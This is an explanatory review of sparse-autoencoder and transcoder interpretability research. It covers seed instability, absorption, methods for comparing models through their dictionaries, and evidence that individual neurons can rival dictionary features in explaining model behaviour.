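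Training for sparsity plausibly explains such combinations. Suppose every input is a circle, square or triangle coloured red, green or blue. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as blue square, with only one active at a time. Training for sparsity favours the nine latents, even though the network may represent only six features.

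Two networks with the same six features could therefore yield dictionaries that hardly match. If all nine combinations are equally common and each latent is either on or off, the latent for blue in one dictionary correlates at only 0.5 with the latent for blue squares in the other.

### Absorption

The base64 latent described earlier split into three in a larger dictionary, which is fairly harmless because all three parts are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give a similar example from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They also identified a more troublesome problem, in which a latent appears to detect a feature reliably but unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs that have it.

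Latent 6510 of one of these SAEs fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a component of "starts with S". This component is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the letter. They call this absorption because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

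Sparsity also explains this. "Short" always starts with S, so using one latent for both facts means fewer active latents with no loss of accuracy. In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when Chanin and colleagues made one feature occur only when another did. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

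Absorption can make two networks look different if their dictionaries have different gaps. Suppose each dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" that misses a fifth of such words, and no word is missed by both. Each latent then fires on 80% of the words, and both fire on 60%. If such words are rare in the text, the latents correlate at about $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, even though both networks represent the first letter perfectly. The decoder directions could still be identical, so the apparent difference depends on whether a researcher matches latents by activation or by direction.

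But absorption is probably not the main reason seeds disagree. Absorption becomes rarer when more latents can be active, yet Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds also shrinks.

### Stable latents and shared subspaces

If a latent has no match in a second SAE, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may describe the same activity with different directions. To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did.

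About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the overlaps of 30% and 42%, but the matching rule is looser because it ignores the encoder. The model and dictionary also differ. An overlap between two models means little without a baseline that uses the same matching rule.

The reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable latents, then groups of unstable latents four times as large, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Explanations written by a language model mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

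This is encouraging for comparisons of what two models mostly do, because two dictionaries can disagree about many latents and still agree on the important ones. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because a latent that fires on one token in a million barely affects average error, no matter what it represents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found some order among the unstable directions, which filled fewer of the layer's dimensions than the stable ones did. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of the total, compared with about 80% for stable directions. The main dimensions from one SAE also captured much of the variation among unstable directions in another. The SAEs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

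Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from nearly every seed recovered the other 80 features, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

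As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models arise in this way. The shared region is also large, covering about 460 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or 60%. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so agreement between subspaces is only informative if it clearly exceeds 60%.

### Making dictionaries more stable

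The type of SAE makes a big difference. These are some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer and dictionary size (JumpReLU is a type of SAE that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent):

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
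| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible dictionary has the worst reconstruction. Giving up some reconstruction accuracy may be worthwhile when comparing models, although an L1 penalty also caused many crosscoder latents to appear exclusive to one model when they were not. Another option is to pool latents from many seeds and keep those that reappear most often. After brief further training, a dictionary built this way reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. This method requires several SAEs for each model and leaves out the rare features that an auditor might be looking for.

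As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before it learns the same latents as one trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3% over the same range. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have stopped changing.

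These SAEs probably also started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same number (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). If the SAEs had different seeds, the numbering would be arbitrary and these shared numbers would be very unlikely. With different seeds, the match rates might have been even lower.

A shared starting point can also inflate the measured similarity between models or layers. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, and they suspect that earlier success in matching latents between layers depended on the shared seed.

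Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

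They also report that steering with a latent succeeded about twice as often with the penalty, in 13.0% of trials compared with 6.3%. These rates include only latents for which a language model gave a valid explanation, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one. If the other 115 counted as failures, the penalised SAE's rate would be 8.0%, so most of the improvement depends on leaving them out.

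### Random networks and random dictionaries

Interpretability scores can't show which of two disagreeing dictionaries is right, because dictionaries trained on random networks can score well too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model explained each latent, then used the explanation to identify the tokens that activate the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, SAEs for the random and trained networks got similar scores.

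A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues tested this by giving every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. They also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. In random models, latents responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers.

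Seed stability did separate trained networks from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, hardly any latents were stable across seeds, although many still had high interpretability scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes the complementary test, which keeps the trained network but makes part of the SAE random. In one version, the researchers initialized each decoder direction randomly and kept its cosine similarity to that initial direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE's latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE's. It also did about as well as the ordinary SAE on tests of how precisely researchers can edit facts through the latents.

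These directions are less random than they might seem, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in some new, learned direction ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Freezing the decoder completely lowered the score for editing facts from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.62, and sharply reduced the explained variance. Learning therefore matters, but we can't use the usual scores to tell a fully learned dictionary from one that stays close to random directions.

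A comparison across seeds would distinguish them. If two of these constrained SAEs learn exactly the same feature, the random starting directions of the two latents are still almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the latents' cosine similarity is only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, below the threshold of 0.7. Both dictionaries could therefore look highly interpretable while sharing almost no latents.

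### Latents that ignore word sense

Even a stable latent might not be monosemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, looked at words with several meanings, such as "bank". They took 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had labelled each word's meaning, and compared SAE latents on two senses of each. They called a latent sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average activation differed between them by less than half a standard deviation.

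Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the latents active on these words were sense-blind in GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. A GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many latents did no better, so the sense-blindness doesn't seem to come from having too few latents.

These are averages over words, not shares of the whole dictionary, so a latent that fires on many words counts many times. One latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words. It contributes 0.57 to that layer's average of 2.7 sense-blind latents per word, or about a fifth. The share of distinct latents that ignore word sense could therefore be well below 18%.

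A sense-blind latent may also have a single meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that a latent for the word "bank" can be monosemantic for the word, though not for a concept. This explanation doesn't fit the layer 8 latent, which fires on nearly half of all inputs, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its published label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". This mismatch is a reason not to rely on labels when matching latents across models.

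Comparing latents for words can also miss a difference between models. If one model distinguishes the two meanings of "bank" better than another, both might still have a latent for the word itself, and these two latents would match very well.

### Subtracting the same-network baseline

Suppose two dictionaries trained on model A with different random seeds share only 30% of their latents, and the dictionaries of models A and B share 25%. Then only the 5-point shortfall can count as a difference between the models, although the 25% figure on its own would suggest that they are very different.

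The shortfall needs an error bar that reflects variation between training runs. One seed affects the whole dictionary, so its latents are not independent. Treating 131,072 latents as independent would give a share of 30% a standard error of only 0.13 percentage points, which would make the result look misleadingly precise.

Suppose the overlap has a standard deviation of 2 points across pairs of SAEs. With one pair within model A and one pair across the models, the standard error of the shortfall is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5, so the models may not differ at all. With five independent pairs of each kind, the standard error is $\sqrt{4/5 + 4/5} \approx 1.3$ points, and the interval is roughly 2 to 8. If the same SAE appears in several pairs, the pairs are not independent and the calculated interval is too narrow.

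Model B needs a baseline too. If two dictionaries trained on B with different seeds share only 20% of their features, then a 25% overlap between A and B falls between the baselines for A and B and is not evidence that the models differ.

If the 30% are stable latents that reappear from almost every seed, a clear 5-point shortfall means that a sixth of model A's reproducible latents have no counterpart in B. It doesn't mean that the models differ in 5% of their features, because the comparison gives no information about the other 70%, which don't reappear even in a second dictionary trained on A.

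Wang and colleagues' results for Pythia and Mamba show how much a baseline can matter. The average best match for Pythia's latents was 0.68 in Mamba, 0.72 in a second Pythia trained from another seed, and 0.81 in a second SAE on the same Pythia. Mamba's score is 0.32 short of a perfect match, but 0.19 of that gap appears even when the model stays the same. Changing the model's seed adds another 0.09, which leaves only about 0.04 for the difference in architecture. The last figure may be slightly too low, since Mamba has twice as many latents to match, but it is still a small part of the gap.

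### Controls for comparing two models

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to compare two models by their dictionaries:

1. Train several SAEs on each model, with a different seed for each. Use the same text, dictionary size, sparsity and training length throughout.
2. Match latents within each model and across the two models by the same rule. Cosine similarity between directions usually has no meaning across separately trained models, so the baseline must then use activations as well.
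3. Report the shortfall from both baselines, with an error bar that reflects variation between SAEs. Repeat the comparison with at least one other dictionary size, because a difference that depends on size may come from splitting or composition.
4. For latents that reappear within one model but have no match in the other, test whether a group of the other model's latents predicts them. Compare the result with the same number of randomly chosen latents.
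5. Repeat the matching on randomly initialised copies of both models, to see how many matches come from the text and the architecture alone.

The same dictionary settings may still suit one model better than the other, as seemed possible for the six vision transformers. The within-model baselines can show this if one model's dictionaries are much less stable than the other's.

None of these steps establishes what a latent means. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that a latent's recurrence across runs doesn't validate its description. They recommend testing the description on new text, including passages that could easily be mistaken for examples of the supposed feature. For example, a test of the claim that only one model has a feature for legal citations should include other kinds of abbreviation.

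## Where neurons do as well as dictionary features

A network's neurons stay the same when a researcher repeats an analysis with another seed, so the disagreement between dictionaries doesn't affect them. Researchers turned away from neurons anyway, because single neurons seemed hard to understand and to have little effect on their own. Work published in 2026 suggests that both impressions came partly from how earlier studies measured neurons.

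### The evidence against neurons

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. They randomly sampled latents from an SAE with about a million latents and correlated each with every neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. It also rated the latents as responding more specifically to what their explanations described.

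The neurons came from MLP layers (the feedforward part of each transformer block), while the latents came from the residual stream. A latent there can draw on the output of many layers, so some of the gap may be due to where the units are in the network, as in the comparison of Pythia and Mamba.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported a larger gap for factual knowledge in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They selected units that were highly active on a set of facts and had GPT-4o mini predict each unit's activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.6 for residual-stream latents, roughly four times the figure for neurons. Removing the selected latents reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, or 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons.

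Both ratios probably overstate the difference. Chen and colleagues point out that a fact can activate 20 or more neurons but fewer latents, so the neuron average includes more marginal units. When they scored units one at a time, highly active latents reached about 0.7 and highly active neurons stayed below 0.4. Removing a latent also meant replacing the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, and the error in that reconstruction may have caused some of the drop in probability. Still, the latents did better in every version of the test.

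### Neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs for a particular behaviour. A circuit is a set of units that is enough to produce the behaviour when every other unit is held at its average activation. If $s(C)$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer with only circuit $C$ working normally, then

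$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit is held at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness uses the same formula but holds the circuit at its average and leaves everything else working, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

Earlier comparisons had found that neuron circuits needed far more units than SAE circuits. According to Arora and colleagues, those comparisons measured the wrong units, because they treated the entries of an MLP layer's output as neurons. An MLP layer first computes its neurons' activations, $h$, and then mixes them into an output, $W_{\text{down}} h$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $h$ has 14,336 entries and the output has 4,096. Each output entry is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations. No nonlinear function acts on the output entries separately, so there is no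 reason to expect a single entry to have its own meaning.

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 others. Using the activations instead of the output made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

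Changing the method for estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap. Both the old and new methods multiply the change in a unit's activation between two paired sentences by a gradient, which measures how much the model's preference responds to that unit. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several activation levels between those of the two sentences, and the result is noisy in deep models. The new method, RelP, computes a single gradient in a copy of the model whose nonlinear steps are frozen at their current values. All the final tests used the original model.

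With RelP, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in a model with about 459,000 neurons. (The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two units.) Neurons also came close to SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. Neuron circuits don't need an error unit, but the SAE circuits could include one for the SAE's reconstruction error, even though nobody can say what that error represents.

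This is good evidence that neurons are efficient units for explaining a behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are monosemantic. In a test with only four sentence patterns, most of a neuron's other meanings never come up. A neuron that handles plural subjects and also fires on Korean text would seem to respond only to plural subjects. One neuron in the agreement circuit does mix roles. It activates positively at the end of English phrases that join two names, and negatively on plural forms in other languages.

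### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six categories, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had used a learned dictionary to find the same six categories in a different model.

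Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups of neurons. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the group for saying a capital had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it made the model name the state instead of its capital.

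The 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense, so we can't tell from them how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. In a study of 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found neurons that affect the answer almost only when the sum ends in a particular digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 distinguishes them from other sums almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Matching neurons between two models by description would probably miss this neuron's counterpart.

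### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Only a few of its latents are active at a time, so it provides a sparse substitute for the layer's computation, which researchers use to trace circuits.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. To recognise these copies, they first had to work out which input direction a neuron responds to. Most recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input, $g$ and $u$, after passing $g$ through a nonlinear function. That function barely changes $g$ when $g$ is large, so a strong activation is approximately

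$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big]$$

The activation is strongly positive when $u + g$ is large, and strongly negative when $u$ is very negative and $g$ is large. Positive and negative activations thus correspond to two roughly perpendicular directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the two signs as separate units, much as Cammarata does with neuron poles, because otherwise a neuron with one clear meaning for each sign would look polysemantic.

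They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with one of a neuron's two input directions, and its decoder direction is equally close to that neuron's output weights. Such close matches almost never happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. These are the results with the 0.6 threshold for four sizes of Gemma 3, two-thirds of the way through each model:

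| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the others. The pattern also appeared in transcoders for Qwen and Llama models, where neuron features usually accounted for about half or more of the activations. Neuron features are rare in early layers.

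Neuron features also account for most of what a transcoder gets right about how the layer works. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how similarly the layer's output and the transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for all the other latents together.

### Which latents survive a change of seed

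Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They matched latents much as Paulo and Belrose had, with a threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Their published counts imply these approximate rates:

| Latents in the transcoder | Neuron features that reappear | Other latents that reappear | Neuron features as a share of all that reappear |
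|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% | 78% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% | 62% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% | 48% |

The high rates in the first column aren't guaranteed by definition. If two directions each have a similarity of 0.7 with the same neuron but are otherwise unrelated, their similarity with each other is only 0.49.

In these transcoders, most of the instability is in latents that don't copy neurons. Many of those latents had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which is a reason for them to differ between seeds. But about half of the latents that reappear in the largest transcoder are not neuron features (last column). Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a substantial number of such latents in JumpReLU transcoders, and they don't know what these represent. Some may be real features that the network spreads over several neurons.

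The share of neuron features also depends on where training starts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder at neuron directions instead of random ones, 92% of its latents ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% otherwise. Reconstruction was just as good, so many different dictionaries evidently satisfy the training objective. Alignment with neurons therefore means more when a latent started from a random direction and moved towards a neuron.

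### What transcoders still add

Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder latents when the text excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten excerpts for each of two units and had to decide which unit an eleventh belonged to. When the excerpts came from a unit's whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. This may explain some of the conflict with earlier studies, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

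The range of activations also matters for the low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose a neuron responds to one rare feature with positive activations and to another, equally often, with negative ones. Suppose also that a latent fires on a third of the positive cases, since neuron features in Gemma 3 4B fire about a third as often as their neurons. If all activations are either on or off, the latent and the neuron correlate at only $\sqrt{1/6} \approx 0.41$, and weak background activity in the neuron would lower the correlation further. A correlation of 0.3 therefore doesn't rule out a close relationship. But Templeton and colleagues also inspected some of the best-matching neurons by eye and found almost no resemblance in meaning, which this calculation can't explain.

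Transcoders do better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the chosen neuron. In the translation task they examined, the model used three polysemantic neurons for the colour red rather than a single dedicated one, and transcoder latents isolated the colour by combining a few neurons at a time.

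The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons and use only some of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the match rate for phrases was 20.1%.

### Is packing arbitrary?

All of this concerns single networks. Comparing two networks neuron by neuron also requires them to pack their features in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do.

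In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of SAE latents with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. Many of the same pairs appeared in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They then added text that activates one member of a pair to prompts for larger Llama and Gemma models, and checked whether words related to the other member became more likely. This worked slightly better than adding random text for some kinds of feature, such as locations, but had no clear effect for several others. They also steered two of the larger models by adding directions computed from such text to the models' activity. After they tuned the strength, this brought more related words into the ten most likely predictions in over 95% of cases for features such as locations, names and emotions.

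Gong and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is not just an accident of training. The shared pairs support this better than the tests on larger models do. In those tests, the added text had small effects, which ordinary associations between words could produce even if the models shared no overlaps. Steering worked more reliably, but in the two small models its effect depended little on how much the two features overlapped, so its success is weak evidence that the larger models share the overlaps. Language models found a plausible indirect association in only 27.7% of the shared pairs, but they may have missed some. For one pair the language models judged unrelated, Gong and colleagues suggest that Beethoven's deafness links him to frustration. If overlaps follow such associations in text, models trained on similar text should tend to share them.

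Overlap between features is only one part of packing, because rotating a network's activity changes the neurons but not the overlaps. Evidence about the neuron axes has to come from a score that changes when one network's activity is rotated, such as the one Khosla and Williams (2023) propose in *Soft Matching Distance*.

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across individual brains, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons. If some axes work better than others, that could explain why separately trained networks arrive at the same ones.

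*Contravariance Theory* derives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose a linear map plus a constant exactly relates the activity of two ReLU networks, both at one layer and at the next. A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary among the inputs, which puts a bend in the next layer's response. A linear map can't create or remove a bend, so the other network must have a neuron that switches at the same boundary. The two neurons' inputs before the ReLU are then the same apart from scale.

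The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses. If a task requires at least $k$ of the $d$ neurons in a layer, the theorem guarantees a match for a fraction $k/d$ of them. This is every neuron if the task needs the whole layer, but only 10% if it needs 100 of 1,000 neurons. Real networks usually have spare neurons, and no linear map relates one network exactly to another, so the theorem is compatible with the finding that only about 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons are universal across seeds.

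### What shared packing would change

If two networks mixed the same features in the same way, apart from the order of their neurons, neuron matching and CKA would both give a score of 1. Any lower score would then point to a difference in features, and no dictionary would be needed to detect it. This would undermine the second premise of the argument for dictionaries, that networks differ in how they mix features.

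Partly shared packing helps less than one might expect. In the random model used earlier, suppose that corresponding weights in the two networks have a correlation of $r$. If both networks represent the same $n$ features with $m$ neurons, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx r^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

In the earlier example with 100 neurons and 1,000 features, a correlation of 0.7 raises the score from 0.09 to 0.54, so identical features still look quite different. False differences become negligible only when the packings are nearly the same. The studies of shared axes show that networks are more alike than expected by chance, which is a much weaker condition.

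Sharing may also vary with the kind of network. In the toy networks of Longon and colleagues, the features were independent of each other, so little in the data would lead two networks to pack them the same way. Natural images and text have much more structure, but the low share of universal neurons in GPT-2 suggests that this structure isn't enough to make most neurons match, at least in that model.

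### Good units without counterparts

Arora and colleagues show that small neuron circuits exist in both Llama and Gemma models. A researcher could therefore compare the sizes of the two models' circuits for subject-verb agreement, which only requires counting the units in each model separately. This doesn't mean that Llama's neuron for plural nouns has a counterpart in Gemma.

Two networks can have neurons that are easy to interpret but don't match. Some neurons in Gemma 3 4B respond most strongly at a particular number of characters into a line of text, which helps a model place line breaks. One network's neurons might peak at 10, 30 and 50 characters, and another's at 20, 40 and 60. Both networks would track position equally well, and every neuron would have a simple description, but no neuron in one network would have an exact match in the other.

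The seed results for transcoders don't carry over to two networks either. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder on the same network, so latents that copied the network's neurons could reappear. A network trained from another seed has different neurons, and a latent that copies one of them may be no easier to match than the neuron itself. To test this, researchers could train transcoders on two networks with different seeds and check whether latents that copy neurons match across the networks more often than other latents do.

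### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy

The matching problem mostly disappears when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because researchers can pair neurons by position. They don't have to train a dictionary, so no training objective pushes units towards being shared or exclusive, and no reconstruction error can obscure a difference. Comparing a model with itself gives a perfect match, as it should. The method also takes little enough compute to apply to many checkpoints during training, and Arora and colleagues cite the extra compute dictionaries would need for this as a reason to prefer neurons.

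Polysemanticity can still hide real differences here. If a neuron responds equally to ten unrelated features and fine-tuning removes its response to one of them, the old and new versions of the neuron still correlate at $\sqrt{9/10} \approx 0.95$. Someone who looks only for neurons with low correlations will miss this change. And a rise in a neuron's average activation doesn't show which of its meanings is responsible.

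Researchers can reduce this problem by looking at the inputs on which a neuron's activation changed most, treating positive and negative activations separately. They can also trace the circuit for the same behaviour in both models and compare how much each neuron contributes. Tracing works best when they already suspect which behaviour has changed. In an open-ended search, prompts about one behaviour might not reveal that a neuron's response to something else has changed.

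Neurons are also a poor choice for features that a model spreads across many of them, as Gemma 3 4B seems to do with two-word phrases. Fine-tuning could change the model's response to one such phrase through small adjustments to many neurons, none of which would stand out. The residual stream has no neurons, so comparing two models there requires a dictionary or some other way to choose directions.
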